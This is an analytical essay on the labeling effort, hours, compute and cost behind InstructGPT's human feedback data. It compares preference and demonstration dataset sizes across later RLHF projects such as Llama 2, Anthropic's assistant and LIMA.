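| Estimating labeling work | Ranked prompts, including validation | 51,094 |
| Estimating the reward model's computation | Responses scored in training | 132,828 to 298,863 |
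| Checking how many terms enter the loss | Pairs, after removing ties | Several hundred thousand |

Comparing InstructGPT with a project that collected separate pairs is harder, because no single number converts rankings into pairs. But a ranking is worth at least one pair, since anyone could keep one pair and discard the rest, and at most as much as all its pairs would be if people had judged each separately. InstructGPT's training rankings were therefore worth between 33,207 and several hundred thousand separately judged pairs.

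How much larger InstructGPT's training set is than *WebGPT*'s depends on the unit. OpenAI released 19,578 comparisons from *WebGPT*, each between two answers to the same question. InstructGPT's set is 1.7 times as large if each ranking counts as one judgment, and between 10 and 61 times as large if the rankings are split into pairs, before ties are removed. For someone planning to collect single pairs, 33,000 understates the data InstructGPT used, because each ranking held more information than one pair. Someone planning to collect rankings of four to nine responses can compare the number of prompts directly.

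## Labour hours and cost

Measuring labour in hours avoids the choice between counting rankings and counting pairs, but OpenAI has published only one figure for hours. In August 2022 Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that fine-tuning InstructGPT used less than 2% of GPT-3's pretraining compute and "about 20,000 hours of human feedback". They gave no breakdown and did not explain how they arrived at the number.

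"Human feedback" could mean all of the labelers' work or only the rankings. The hours may or may not include the validation data, or the time labelers spent taking a screening test, being trained and judging the finished models.

It is also unclear which models the figure covers. In the same sentence, the claim that people prefer InstructGPT to a pretrained model 100 times larger is a result for the 1.3B model, while the compute figure fits the 175B model. The updated versions that OpenAI was selling in January 2022 used the same human data, so the choice of version matters only if OpenAI collected more data between January and August.

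### The labelers and their task

Ouyang and colleagues kept the team to about 40 people, who worked on the task full-time, because a small group made close communication easier. The labelers had detailed instructions and a shared chat room where they could ask the researchers questions. To be hired, candidates generally had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time, both on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank responses. They also wrote demonstrations for sensitive prompts, for which OpenAI looked for an average score of 6 out of 7. Of the 19 labelers who answered a voluntary survey, 17 had a university degree, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%).

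Before ranking a set of responses, the labeler read the prompt, gave each response an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it. Ouyang and colleagues list 11 such questions, including whether the response attempted the wrong task, made up facts or gave harmful advice. Counting the score and the 11 questions, a set of four responses required 48 answers and a set of nine required 108. OpenAI changed the list during the project, so some tasks may have had fewer questions.

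### Is 20,000 hours plausible?

If 40 labelers split 20,000 hours equally, each would have worked 500 hours, or twelve and a half 40-hour weeks. Leike writes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that the whole process took about nine months for GPT-3. Forty people working full-time for nine months would put in roughly 62,000 hours, so the 20,000-hour total fits a team that labeled for about a third of that period, or one whose members came and went.

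Labelers produced 65,472 demonstrations and rankings, including validation data, at an average of 18.3 minutes each. Demonstrations probably took less time than rankings, since most were a sentence or two. If demonstrations averaged five minutes, rankings would have averaged 22.

A rough estimate of the time per ranking is lower. Prompts averaged about 150 words. If responses averaged 75 words, and labelers read 200 words a minute, spent five seconds on each question and took two minutes for the final ranking, a set of four responses would take about 8 minutes and a set of nine about 15. With an even mix of set sizes, all 51,094 rankings would take about 10,000 hours. Demonstrations, at five minutes each, would add 1,200 hours.

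That leaves nearly 9,000 hours, but there was plenty of other work to fill them:

- Labelers had to check facts, and they read some prompts only to skip them because the task was too unclear.
- They wrote thousands of prompts as well as responses.
- They evaluated models. Judging one set of responses for each of the 3,196 test prompts, at 18 minutes a set, would take almost 1,000 hours, and OpenAI compared many models.
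- Annotators removed personal information from customers' prompts. The three training sets contain about 59,000 such prompts, so a minute on each would add nearly 1,000 hours. More than half of these were PPO prompts, so even the "unlabeled" data took some human work.

Labeling times in other OpenAI projects were similar. For *WebGPT*, contractors took about 15 minutes to write a demonstration and 10 minutes to compare two answers, or five minutes per answer. At 18.3 minutes a set, InstructGPT's labelers would have spent between two and five minutes per response, on tasks that were mostly easier. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which people compared pairs of short summaries, reports that its training set took "thousands of labeler hours". That dataset had at least 64,000 comparisons, so each thousand hours works out to about a minute per comparison. InstructGPT's sets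 were larger and came with many more questions, so several times as many hours is reasonable.

The 20,000-hour total is therefore believable, whether or not it includes evaluation and training. The 18-minute average is less useful for planning a new project, because it may include much work that produced no training data.

### The compute share

Ouyang and colleagues measure compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The SFT and final training runs of the 175B model bear out OpenAI's "less than 2%":

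(4.9 + 60)/3,640 = 1.8%

Most of this compute probably had little to do with human data. The pretraining text that OpenAI mixed in during the last stage may have come to 4.2 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the mixed-in text would account for

6 × 175 billion × 4.2 billion ≈ 4.4 × 10²¹ operations

or about 51 of the 60 petaflop/s-days. Learning from the reward model's scores would have taken only about 9.

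Ouyang and colleagues write that the cost was a fraction of GPT-3's even "including experimental runs", but they give figures only for the two 175B models. Omitting the 6B reward model makes a negligible difference, because one pass over its training data would have taken less than 0.3 petaflop/s-days even if labelers had ranked nine responses for every prompt and each example had filled the model's context window.

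The total also omits experiments, which is a more serious gap. OpenAI tried five learning rates for the 175B SFT model, and if each trial ran to the end, the search took 24.5 petaflop/s-days instead of 4.9. That alone would raise the total from 1.8% to 2.3% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. OpenAI also trained the two smaller sizes, a 175B version without the pretraining text, and 175B reward models that proved unstable. It ran many tests of training settings, mostly on the 1.3B model, and had trained earlier generations of InstructGPT to collect prompts and responses. The full total could be several times 1.8% and still be small compared with pretraining.

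### An estimate in dollars

OpenAI has not published how much it spent on labeling or what it paid per hour. In the labeler survey, 17 of the 19 respondents agreed that the pay was fair and the other two were neutral.

Reported pay for data work varies widely. BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023) reports TIME magazine's finding that the lowest-paid workers labeling disturbing text for ChatGPT's content filter took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour. These were not InstructGPT's labelers. AFP found that Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, advertised $30 to $50 an hour for specialists such as biologists and programmers. InstructGPT's labelers were mostly graduates but worked on general tasks, so their pay probably fell between these rates.

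| Average cost to OpenAI per hour | Cost of 20,000 hours | Cost per demonstration or ranking |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $40,000 | $0.61 |
| $10 | $200,000 | $3.05 |
| $30 | $600,000 | $9.16 |
| $50 | $1,000,000 | $15.27 |

A reasonable estimate of the labeling cost is $200,000 to $600,000. This assumes that OpenAI paid $10 to $30 an hour, including Upwork and Scale AI's fees, and that the paid labeling took 20,000 hours in total. It excludes the salaries of OpenAI's own staff.

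At the same rates, a comparison would cost $1.67 to $5 and a demonstration $2.50 to $7.50, based on the timings in *WebGPT*. Estimates based on market prices are lower, but for simpler tasks. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that it costs $0.67 for a person to compare two summaries, based on 304 words of reading at Google Cloud's price of about 11 cents per 50 words. This excludes the cost of training annotators. *HRLAIF* (2024), a study of replacing human judgments with a model's, gives a cost of 6.3 yuan per pair with three annotators, or about 30 US cents per judgment.

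If each InstructGPT ranking cost $3 to $9 and the set sizes were evenly mixed, the average cost per pair would have been 16 to 47 cents, which looks cheap by comparison. But the pairs within a ranking overlap, so they were worth less than the same number of separate judgments.

### Why OpenAI concluded that alignment was cheap

Ouyang and colleagues argue that training a model to follow its users' intentions costs little relative to pretraining. It took a small share of the compute, and human data did more for users than making the model over 100 times larger. They concluded that investing in the alignment of existing models was more cost-effective than training bigger ones, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought. Ouyang made a similar case in a talk, suggesting that spending on human feedback might do more good than spending on compute. Andresen (2022) summarizes the talk in *OpenAI's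 InstructGPT*, published on the website of Scale AI, which supplied some of the labelers and stood to benefit from that conclusion.

The conclusion is fair for the 175B model, but the compute share understates the cost because it leaves out labour. This section assumes that a graphics processor sustains 0.1 petaflop/s, about a third of the advertised peak of Nvidia's A100, and rents for $2 to $4 an hour. OpenAI's real costs may have differed.

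| Item | Petaflop/s-days | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the 175B GPT-3 | 3,640 | $1.7 million to $3.5 million |
| The two reported 175B fine-tuning runs | 64.9 | $31,000 to $62,000 |
| 20,000 hours of labeling | | $200,000 to $600,000 |

On these assumptions, the labeling cost at least three times as much as the reported fine-tuning runs. It came to between 6% and 34% of the cost of GPT-3's pretraining run, compared with 1.8% for the fine-tuning runs.

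A company that collected InstructGPT's full dataset for a 1.3B assistant alone would spend many times more on people than on pretraining. Pretraining the 1.3B version of GPT-3 took about 27 petaflop/s-days, which would cost $13,000 to $26,000 at the same prices. OpenAI could spread the expense of the data because it used the same data for all three model sizes.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike makes a "pretty rough" guess that developing InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. The costs he lists include writing the training software, hiring and managing labelers, and the researchers' time. He says most of this cost doesn't depend on the model's size. The process also caused delay, although Leike thought that by the time of ChatGPT, OpenAI could repeat it in about three months by reusing data and code.

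OpenAI also got most of the prompts for its ranking data from customers, and spent little on them beyond the cost of removing personal information. A group without a popular product would have had to buy or write such prompts.

### Prices since 2022

Human judgments have become expensive compared with automated ones. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs about $1 or more, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, while a judgment by an AI model costs less than a cent. Companies that still pay people therefore have reason to reserve them for work that models can't do reliably, which often needs experts.

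Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, reach the opposite conclusion from Ouyang and colleagues about the relative cost of human data and compute. They estimate that data labeling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the compute for training the leading models released that year. The ratio is probably too high, because they compare the labeling companies' revenue, which includes work for many customers and projects, with the cost of the final training runs of six models. Still, Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report they quote.

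Zhu and Kang also apply a price of $100 per expert-made example to individual models. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 140,000 examples in reinforcement learning and about $500,000 of compute. If experts had made every example, the data would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the compute. This cost is hypothetical, since MiniMax did not report what it spent on data and may have produced much of it automatically. The $100 price is also an assumption, but Zhu and Kang point out that the data would still cost more than the compute at $10 per example.

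At $100 each, InstructGPT's 65,472 demonstrations and rankings would cost $6.5 million, more than ten times the upper end of the range estimated for 2022. Most of that increase reflects harder work, since $100 pays for two to three hours of an expert's time at Outlier's advertised rates, while each InstructGPT demonstration or ranking took an average of 18 minutes. The price of general judgments seems to have changed much less. At $10 a prompt, InstructGPT's 51,094 rankings would cost about $510,000 in 2026.

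## Data sizes reported for other models trained this way

OpenAI had run four projects that trained language models on human judgments before InstructGPT, and other laboratories collected much more data soon after it. The counts are hard to compare because one judgment might be a choice between two responses, a choice of the best of four, or a full ranking of nine.

The first paper in the series, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), used GPT-2, the model before GPT-3. Labelers chose the best of four responses, making 5,000 choices for each of two writing-style tasks and 60,000 for each of two summarization tasks. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, *WebGPT* and *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used models of the GPT-3 type and choices between two responses. The last of these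 trained GPT-3 to summarize novels.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes Anthropic's data, and *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the data for Meta's chat models. The table includes validation data because most of these projects emphasize totals.

| Project | Demonstrations | Preference judgments | One judgment | Pairs implied |
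|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, writing style (2019) | None | 5,000 per task | Best of four | 15,000 per task |
| GPT-2, summaries (2019) | None from labelers | 60,000 per task | Best of four | 180,000 per task |
| Reddit summaries (2020) | 123,169, written by Reddit users | 64,832 | One pair | 64,832 |
| Book summaries (2021) | About 100,000, including judgments | Included in the 100,000 | One pair | Unknown |
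| WebGPT (2021) | About 6,000 | About 21,500 | One pair | About 21,500 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 14,378 | 51,094 | Ranking of four to nine | 306,564 to 1,839,384 |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | None from labelers | About 170,000 | One pair, at a turn in a conversation | About 170,000 |
| Llama 2 chat models (2023) | 27,540 | 1,418,091 | One pair, at a turn in a conversation | 1,418,091 |

Each best-of-four choice implies three pairs. The InstructGPT range runs from four responses per ranking to nine, ignoring ties.

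Ziegler and colleagues' 60,000 choices would cover only about 50,000 different sets of summaries, because they sent 5% of their questions to five labelers each and counted every answer, for an average of 1.2 answers per question. *WebGPT* trained its final reward models on about 16,000 of its 21,500 comparisons and used the rest only for evaluation. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* gives a total of 92,000 for the 2020 summary comparisons, 42% more than OpenAI's own paper reports, and does not explain the difference.

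OpenAI spent no labeling time on the largest set of demonstrations in the table. Reddit users had already written short summaries of their own posts, and OpenAI filtered about 3 million of these for quality and length.

### Summarizing books

The book project, which Wu and Ouyang led, is closely related to InstructGPT. Several people worked on both, and the book project used GPT-3 models with 6B and 175B parameters. It also included a direct test of how useful a comparison is relative to a demonstration.

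The books averaged more than 100,000 words, far too long for GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. Wu and colleagues therefore broke the task into steps:

1. A program divides the book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens, and the model summarizes each in at most 128 tokens.
2. The program joins 10 to 13 neighboring summaries, and the model summarizes the result. A typical book has about 20 of these groups.
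3. The process repeats, usually for two more levels, until one summary of the whole book remains.

Labelers worked on one step at a time, reading a passage or a set of joined summaries and then either writing a summary or choosing between two written by the model. A labeler needed more than 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarize it, over 50 times as long as a single step. Wu and colleagues estimate that in the time labelers spent on about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, they could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

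They don't say how many of the 100,000 were demonstrations. A demonstration or a set of three comparisons generally took 10 to 15 minutes, so the total time could be from about 5,600 hours, if nearly all were comparisons, to 25,000 hours, if nearly all were demonstrations. InstructGPT's 20,000 hours fall within that range.

To test the value of each kind of data, Wu and colleagues trained 6B models on the lowest-level task, summarizing passages from the start of a book. Some models learned only from demonstrations, while others learned from half as many demonstrations and an equal number of comparisons, using a reward model and reinforcement learning. The labeling times below use the paper's averages for this task, 6.5 minutes per demonstration and 1.8 minutes per comparison.

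| Demonstrations | Comparisons | Labeling time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 1,080 hours | About equal to the row below |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 690 hours | About equal to the row above |
| 20,000 | 0 | 2,170 hours | Clearly worse than the row below |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,380 hours | Clearly better than the row above |

With 10,000 labels in total, replacing half the demonstrations with comparisons made little difference to quality but saved over a third of the time. With 20,000, the mixture gave better quality and still took less time. Demonstrations had begun to show diminishing returns, even though each contains far more information than a comparison. This is probably because much of the information in a demonstration concerns wording that doesn't matter, while a comparison is directly about the quality of the model's own responses.

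This is some of the best evidence from the GPT-3 family on how to divide a labeling budget, but it covers only one task, one model size and one round of reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's prompts were far more varied, so adding more demonstrations may have kept helping for longer.

The comparisons were quick partly because labelers usually compared all three pairs among three summaries, so they read the passage only once. As in InstructGPT's rankings, the pairs overlap, so the three comparisons yield at most 2.58 bits of information instead of 3.

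For the final evaluation, two labelers read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and scored the models' summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best 175B model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5, but on average its summaries were much worse than the labelers' own.

Some of the 100,000 labels seem not to have helped. Models trained only on the opening part of each book (one group of passages and the summary that joins them) did about as well as models trained on data from every level. The last 175B model, trained on the most data, was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suggest that errors had built up in the summaries labelers saw at higher levels, since labelers agreed less often when those summaries were incoherent. They also couldn't rule out chance or a bug in the training code.

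### What OpenAI disclosed after InstructGPT

For most of 2022, many outside researchers believed that the InstructGPT models on sale were trained with reinforcement learning. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post, retracts this assumption after its author had spent several months discussing the models' odd behavior "due to RLHF" with dozens of people. OpenAI then published a "model index for researchers", which listed each model's training method but no dataset sizes.

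*Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) and *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) record the main entries:

| Model | Method | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | FeedME | Demonstrations, and model responses that labelers rated 7 out of 7 |
| text-davinci-002 | FeedME | The same two kinds |
| text-davinci-003 | PPO | Comparisons, used to train reward models |

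FeedME ("Feedback Made Easy") is supervised fine-tuning on both human-written responses and model responses that labelers gave the top score. The top-rated responses came from a mix of previously trained models, according to a reply from Leike quoted in the LessWrong discussion.

OpenAI said in January 2022 that its commercial models used the same human data as the models in the InstructGPT paper, but FeedME could get many more supervised examples from that data by also using responses that labelers scored 7. Labelers scored every response they ranked, between 132,828 and 298,863 in the reward model's training set. If 20% of them received a 7, the rate for supervised summaries in OpenAI's 2020 study, FeedME would have gained roughly 27,000 to 60,000 examples, two to five times the number of demonstrations. The true rate for InstructGPT is unknown. OpenAI's statement also predates the release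 of text-davinci-002, which may have used newer data.

The release of text-davinci-003 in November 2022 did not include data sizes either. Leike said that aligning it took "very little compute and data" compared with pretraining, according to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*. Scale AI supplied human feedback for the model, but its *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, which compares the model with its predecessor, does not give the amount.

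OpenAI's November 2022 announcement of ChatGPT describes the kinds of data used but not the amounts. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with the help of model-written suggestions. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue form, so ChatGPT probably had more demonstrations than InstructGPT. Trainers also ranked alternative responses.

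OpenAI gave even less detail about GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that the model went through RLHF but omits details of "dataset construction, training method, or similar", citing competition and the safety implications of large models. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) still lists the training data of OpenAI's models as unavailable. InstructGPT's dataset tables are therefore the last detailed data counts for OpenAI's general-purpose assistants.

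### Anthropic's conversations

Anthropic collected its preference data during conversations. A crowdworker wrote a message, the model generated two responses, and the worker picked one before continuing. Each choice counted as one comparison, and a conversation typically produced about four, so 170,000 comparisons came from about 40,000 conversations. Comparisons from one conversation share a topic and much of their text, so they are not fully independent, as with pairs from the same ranking.

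Anthropic began with two separate collections, which *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) lists as 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. *Leftover Lunch* (2023) counts 170,000 comparisons in the public release, nearly half of them from two later sets of helpfulness data. One of these sets came from models that Anthropic updated as new feedback arrived, and the other from a model that generated several responses and kept those that a reward model scored highest. After some cleaning, *Leftover Lunch* used about 151,000 comparisons, 143,000 of them for training.

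Anthropic's published count excludes every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference, so workers must have made more than 170,000 judgments. InstructGPT's count of ranked prompts, by contrast, includes prompts whose responses labelers had marked as tied.

Workers seeking help continued each conversation from the better response, while workers testing for harm continued from the more harmful one, so their conversations became increasingly harmful. The researchers believed that this difference made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have users choose the less harmful response. The 42,000 harm comparisons might have been more useful if they had been collected that way.

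Labelers wrote no demonstrations for these models. Anthropic started from a model it had trained with context distillation, which makes a model respond as if a prompt containing example conversations were always present. A handful of examples thus served part of the purpose of InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations.

### Llama 2 and the decision to stop at 27,540

Touvron and colleagues started with millions of supervised examples from public datasets, but they found that many lacked variety and quality. Their models improved when they instead used a much smaller set that annotators had written for Meta. The final set contained 27,540 examples, about twice as many as InstructGPT's.

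The team stopped there partly because tens of thousands of examples seemed enough for good results. They also examined 180 examples by hand and found that the model's responses were often as good as the annotators'. More demonstrations would mostly have shown the model how to write responses it could already write. The team therefore moved its annotation effort to preferences, since people can often recognize the better of two responses even when they couldn't have written either.

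Meta's decision to stop at 27,540 demonstrations was reasonable, but it rested on a small inspection. The paper includes no experiment that trained the chat model on a different number, such as 5,000 or 50,000, so Meta may have needed far fewer than it collected.

Meta collected far more preference data, 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, compared responses from two versions of the model, and recorded how much better the preferred one was. Later batches used responses from newer models. Meta also trained the reward models on about 1.5 million comparisons from public sources, many of them derived from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Later papers often give only a round number, such as "over 1 million human annotations" in *IterAlign* (2024).

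### Data written or judged by models

Recent datasets are often much larger, but people supplied a much smaller share of their content. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) was an early step in this direction. A model criticized and rewrote its own responses to harmful requests, four times per request, and Anthropic used the revisions as supervised examples. A model also made 182,831 comparisons of which response was less harmful. Anthropic combined these with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people made about 43% of the judgments in the preference data.

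Models soon wrote many of the demonstrations as well. Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023, was trained on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, so the responses it imitated were written by ChatGPT rather than people. The Allen Institute for AI used about 940,000 supervised examples for Tülu 3 in late 2024 and more than 2 million for the instruction-following version of Olmo 3 in late 2025. These collections are roughly 70 and 150 times the size of InstructGPT's demonstration set, but both include large amounts of model-written text, so the human work did not grow in proportion. *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book describes supervised instruction data as scaling to millions of prompts, often with strong gains.

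The preference sets vary even more in who did the judging:

| Dataset | Size | Who wrote the responses | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences (2022) | 385,563 | Reddit users | Reddit users, through votes |
| Safe RLHF data (2023) | About 1 million entries | Models | People |
| Nectar (2023) | 3.8 million pairs | Mostly models | GPT-4 |
| Tülu 3, 70B version (2024) | About 337,000 pairs | Models | Mostly GPT-4o |
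| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | About 40,000 pairs | Models | People |
| SynPref-40M (2025) | 40 million pairs | Mostly models | Models, guided by a smaller set of human labels |

*RED* (2024), a study of reward models, gives the sizes of Nectar and the Safe RLHF data. For Nectar, GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each of about 183,000 prompts. Each ranking contains 21 pairs, which makes 3.8 million pairs in total, calculated the same way as InstructGPT's total. Nectar has 3.6 times as many prompts as InstructGPT's ranking data. It is less clear what the "entries" in the Safe RLHF data count, because people judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and one pair of responses could have produced two entries.

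SynPref-40M, from the Chinese company Skywork, is about ten times the size of the next largest set in the table. Skywork trained its final reward models on 26 million of the preference pairs. Its human annotators checked a much smaller sample, which guided the models that labeled and filtered the rest. Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference, which was judged by people, is smaller than InstructGPT's collection of 51,094 rankings. It appeared three years later and concentrates on harder material such as science, programming and multilingual tasks.

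Many of Olmo 3's roughly 260,000 preference pairs match a response from a strong model with one from a much weaker model. The strong model's response is labeled as better without a person or a model having to compare the two. These pairs can be useful for training, but they shouldn't be counted as human preferences.

### Why the counts differ

Much of the apparent growth in preference data from InstructGPT to Llama 2 comes from counting InstructGPT's data in rankings rather than pairs. Meta collected 28 times as many judgments as OpenAI if each ranking counts as one. But if rankings of each length were equally common, InstructGPT's 51,094 rankings contained about 988,000 pairs before removing ties, and Llama 2's total is only 1.4 times that. The real difference is between 1.4 and 28 times, because pairs from the same ranking overlap.

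Collecting comparisons repeatedly also raises the totals. A reward model is trained on responses that people have compared, and it becomes less reliable when the policy starts producing different kinds of responses. Meta, Anthropic and the book project therefore collected new comparisons on newer models while continuing to train on the old comparisons. Their totals include many comparisons of responses from models they had since replaced. InstructGPT's labelers, by contrast, mostly ranked responses from supervised models.

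The table doesn't show a consistent pattern of general assistants needing more data than models with a single task. The 2020 project collected 64,832 judgments for summarizing Reddit posts, more than InstructGPT's 51,094 for everything its customers asked. *WebGPT* collected only 21,500 for answering questions, but those judgments were slow because labelers had to check an answer against its references. At ten minutes each, they would have taken about 3,600 hours, so they may represent a similar amount of work to the 2020 project's.

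Demonstrations also vary in size. Each *WebGPT* demonstration records a whole session of searching, opening pages, quoting passages and writing an answer, and the model learns from each command. Many of InstructGPT's demonstrations are a sentence or a single label. *WebGPT*'s 6,000 sessions may well contain more actions to imitate than InstructGPT's 14,378 demonstrations contain tasks.

Budgets and deadlines presumably mattered too, though the papers rarely discuss them. Ziegler and colleagues tried several amounts of data and found that 5,000 choices per style task worked about as well as 20,000. But most of the other totals in the table are simply what a team had collected by the time it trained its final models.

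## How many demonstrations are enough

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on 12,725 demonstrations, but a smaller set might have been enough, and a larger one might have been worth collecting. The minimum number needed depends on the quality a developer wants. Whether it is worth collecting more also depends on the price of the data.

Suppose, using invented percentages, that labelers preferred a model's responses to GPT-3's 60% of the time after 500 demonstrations, 70% after 3,000 and 72% after 12,725. A developer aiming for 70% would need 3,000 demonstrations. Collecting the other 9,725 would cost about $24,000 to $73,000, at the $2.50 to $7.50 per demonstration estimated earlier, and add two percentage points. A company with many customers might pay that, while a university group might not.

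OpenAI has not published the real percentages, and Ouyang and colleagues report no experiment that varied the number of demonstrations. Estimates of how many are needed therefore come from other experiments, a few on GPT-3 and most on later models.

### FLAN, T0 and 70 times as many examples

The InstructGPT paper comes closest to testing the effect of quantity when it compares its models with ones trained on FLAN and T0, two public instruction datasets. FLAN has 1.2 million examples. T0 has 96 million, so OpenAI sampled about 1 million to make the amounts comparable. The FLAN and T0 models trained on each example once, whereas the supervised InstructGPT models made 16 passes through their demonstrations. OpenAI used its reward model to score saved versions of the FLAN and T0 models and kept the best of each, which in both cases had trained on 896,000 examples.

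That is 70 times the number of InstructGPT's demonstrations, yet labelers still preferred InstructGPT to either model nearly 80% of the time. InstructGPT had also learned from rankings, so the model trained only on demonstrations is a fairer comparison. Against that model, the FLAN model won 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8% (both ±2 points). Both lost about seven comparisons in ten, a larger gap than Ouyang and colleagues suggest when they call the two models "slightly worse".

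Ouyang and colleagues also blame a lack of variety in public datasets, besides their mismatch with what customers wanted. Researchers build these datasets around tasks that a program can grade, and it is hard to get the range of real users' requests from them. For example, a dataset of 100,000 film reviews to classify gives a model 100,000 examples of one task.

The FLAN model's reward score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so more of the same data probably wouldn't have closed the gap. This is the project's only published curve of quality against the number of supervised examples. It can't be used to predict how a model trained on a smaller set would do, because every point comes from a training run whose learning rate was still falling.

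To separate the effect of quantity from the effects of the tasks, the writers and the variety, OpenAI would have had to train a model on, for example, 2,000 of the labelers' demonstrations or 13,000 examples from FLAN. Given OpenAI's result, 13,000 demonstrations could have been far more than InstructGPT needed, but it is also possible that 100,000 would have been much better.

### Eighty answers for GPT-3

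OpenAI researchers Solaiman and Dennison (2021) had already changed GPT-3's behavior with a far smaller dataset, described in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They wanted the model's answers to sensitive questions to match positions they had written down, such as opposing violence and treating beauty as subjective. They wrote 80 questions, 70 on broad topics such as history and technology and 10 on subjects where the model had done poorly. A professional writer answered each in 40 to 340 words. An earlier attempt, with answers written by one of the researchers, had produced worse results.

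The researchers fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, for two epochs. All but the smallest model received only 40 parameter updates. Human evaluators then rated responses to 40 new questions from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the intended positions. The fine-tuned models scored significantly higher in every category, but the average rating rose from 2.38 to 3.58 on political questions and only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism.

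Solaiman and Dennison also fine-tuned models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, to check whether any well-written text would have the same effect. In the largest model, this reduced toxic language somewhat, but much less than the 80 answers did. Fine-tuning on the 80 answers also did little damage to other abilities. The 175B model stayed within 1% of its original accuracy on 12 of 18 standard tests.

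Before settling on 80 question-and-answer pairs, the researchers fine-tuned the 175B model on increasing numbers of them. Punctuation, response length and success in answering the question mostly stopped improving at around 60 pairs. This result directly estimates how many pairs were enough for InstructGPT's base model, but only for the form of a response to a question. GPT-3 did not have to learn from those 60 pairs how to summarize, rewrite, brainstorm or extract information from a passage.

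Solaiman and Dennison finetuned every model on the same 80 answers, and the ratings improved more in larger models. They suggest that the number of examples needed should fall steadily as models grow exponentially. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it didn't measure how many answers a smaller model would need to catch up.

### A thousand examples for LLaMA

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned the 65B version of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, to act as a general assistant using just 1,000 examples and no preference data. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from a public collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves, in the consistent tone of a helpful assistant.

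LIMA's examples are long, which matters because the paper is often cited as proof that very little data is enough. Multiplying the number of examples from each source by their average response length gives about 685,000 tokens of responses before trimming the longest texts, compared with about 555,000 tokens in InstructGPT's training demonstrations.

| Set | Demonstrations | Average response | All responses together |
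|---|---|---|---|
| PALMS | 80 | 40 to 340 words | At most 27,200 words |
| LIMA | 1,000 | About 510 words | About 510,000 words |
| InstructGPT | 12,725 | About 33 words | About 420,000 words |

LIMA used 92% fewer demonstrations than InstructGPT but slightly more text. It still saved labor, because people had already written most of the responses for other purposes. But Zhou and colleagues warn that preparing such examples takes considerable mental effort and is hard to scale up.

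Human raters compared responses to 300 test prompts and judged LIMA's at least as good as those of text-davinci-003, OpenAI's later PPO model, 65% of the time, and at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. LIMA also did better than the same 65B model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves, found that 44 met the prompt's requirements, and rated half of the 50 excellent.

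The test was somewhat favorable to LIMA. Most of the prompts came from a second group of the paper's authors, who had been in close contact with the group that wrote training examples. Of the 50 prompts used for the graded responses, 43 resembled a training example in format. On 20 prompts that did not, 45% of the responses were excellent and 20% failed. These results are only a little worse than those for the 50 prompts, but the sample is very small.

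LIMA's gaps suggest why a product might need more demonstrations. With only 13 training examples for handling harmful requests, it responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only six of the ten with malicious intent. Its training data included no conversations, and 15 of its 42 conversational responses failed. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations, one in 46 failed, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. Six examples with complicated formats, such as a product page with set headings, noticeably improved its handling of other formats.

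A few dozen examples can evidently teach a behavior, but somebody has to think of the behavior and supply the examples. If an assistant needed 30 examples for each of 300 behaviors, it would need 9,000, which is not far from InstructGPT's total. The 30 and 300 are guesses, but serving a broad range of customers is a plausible reason to collect thousands of demonstrations even when each skill needs few.

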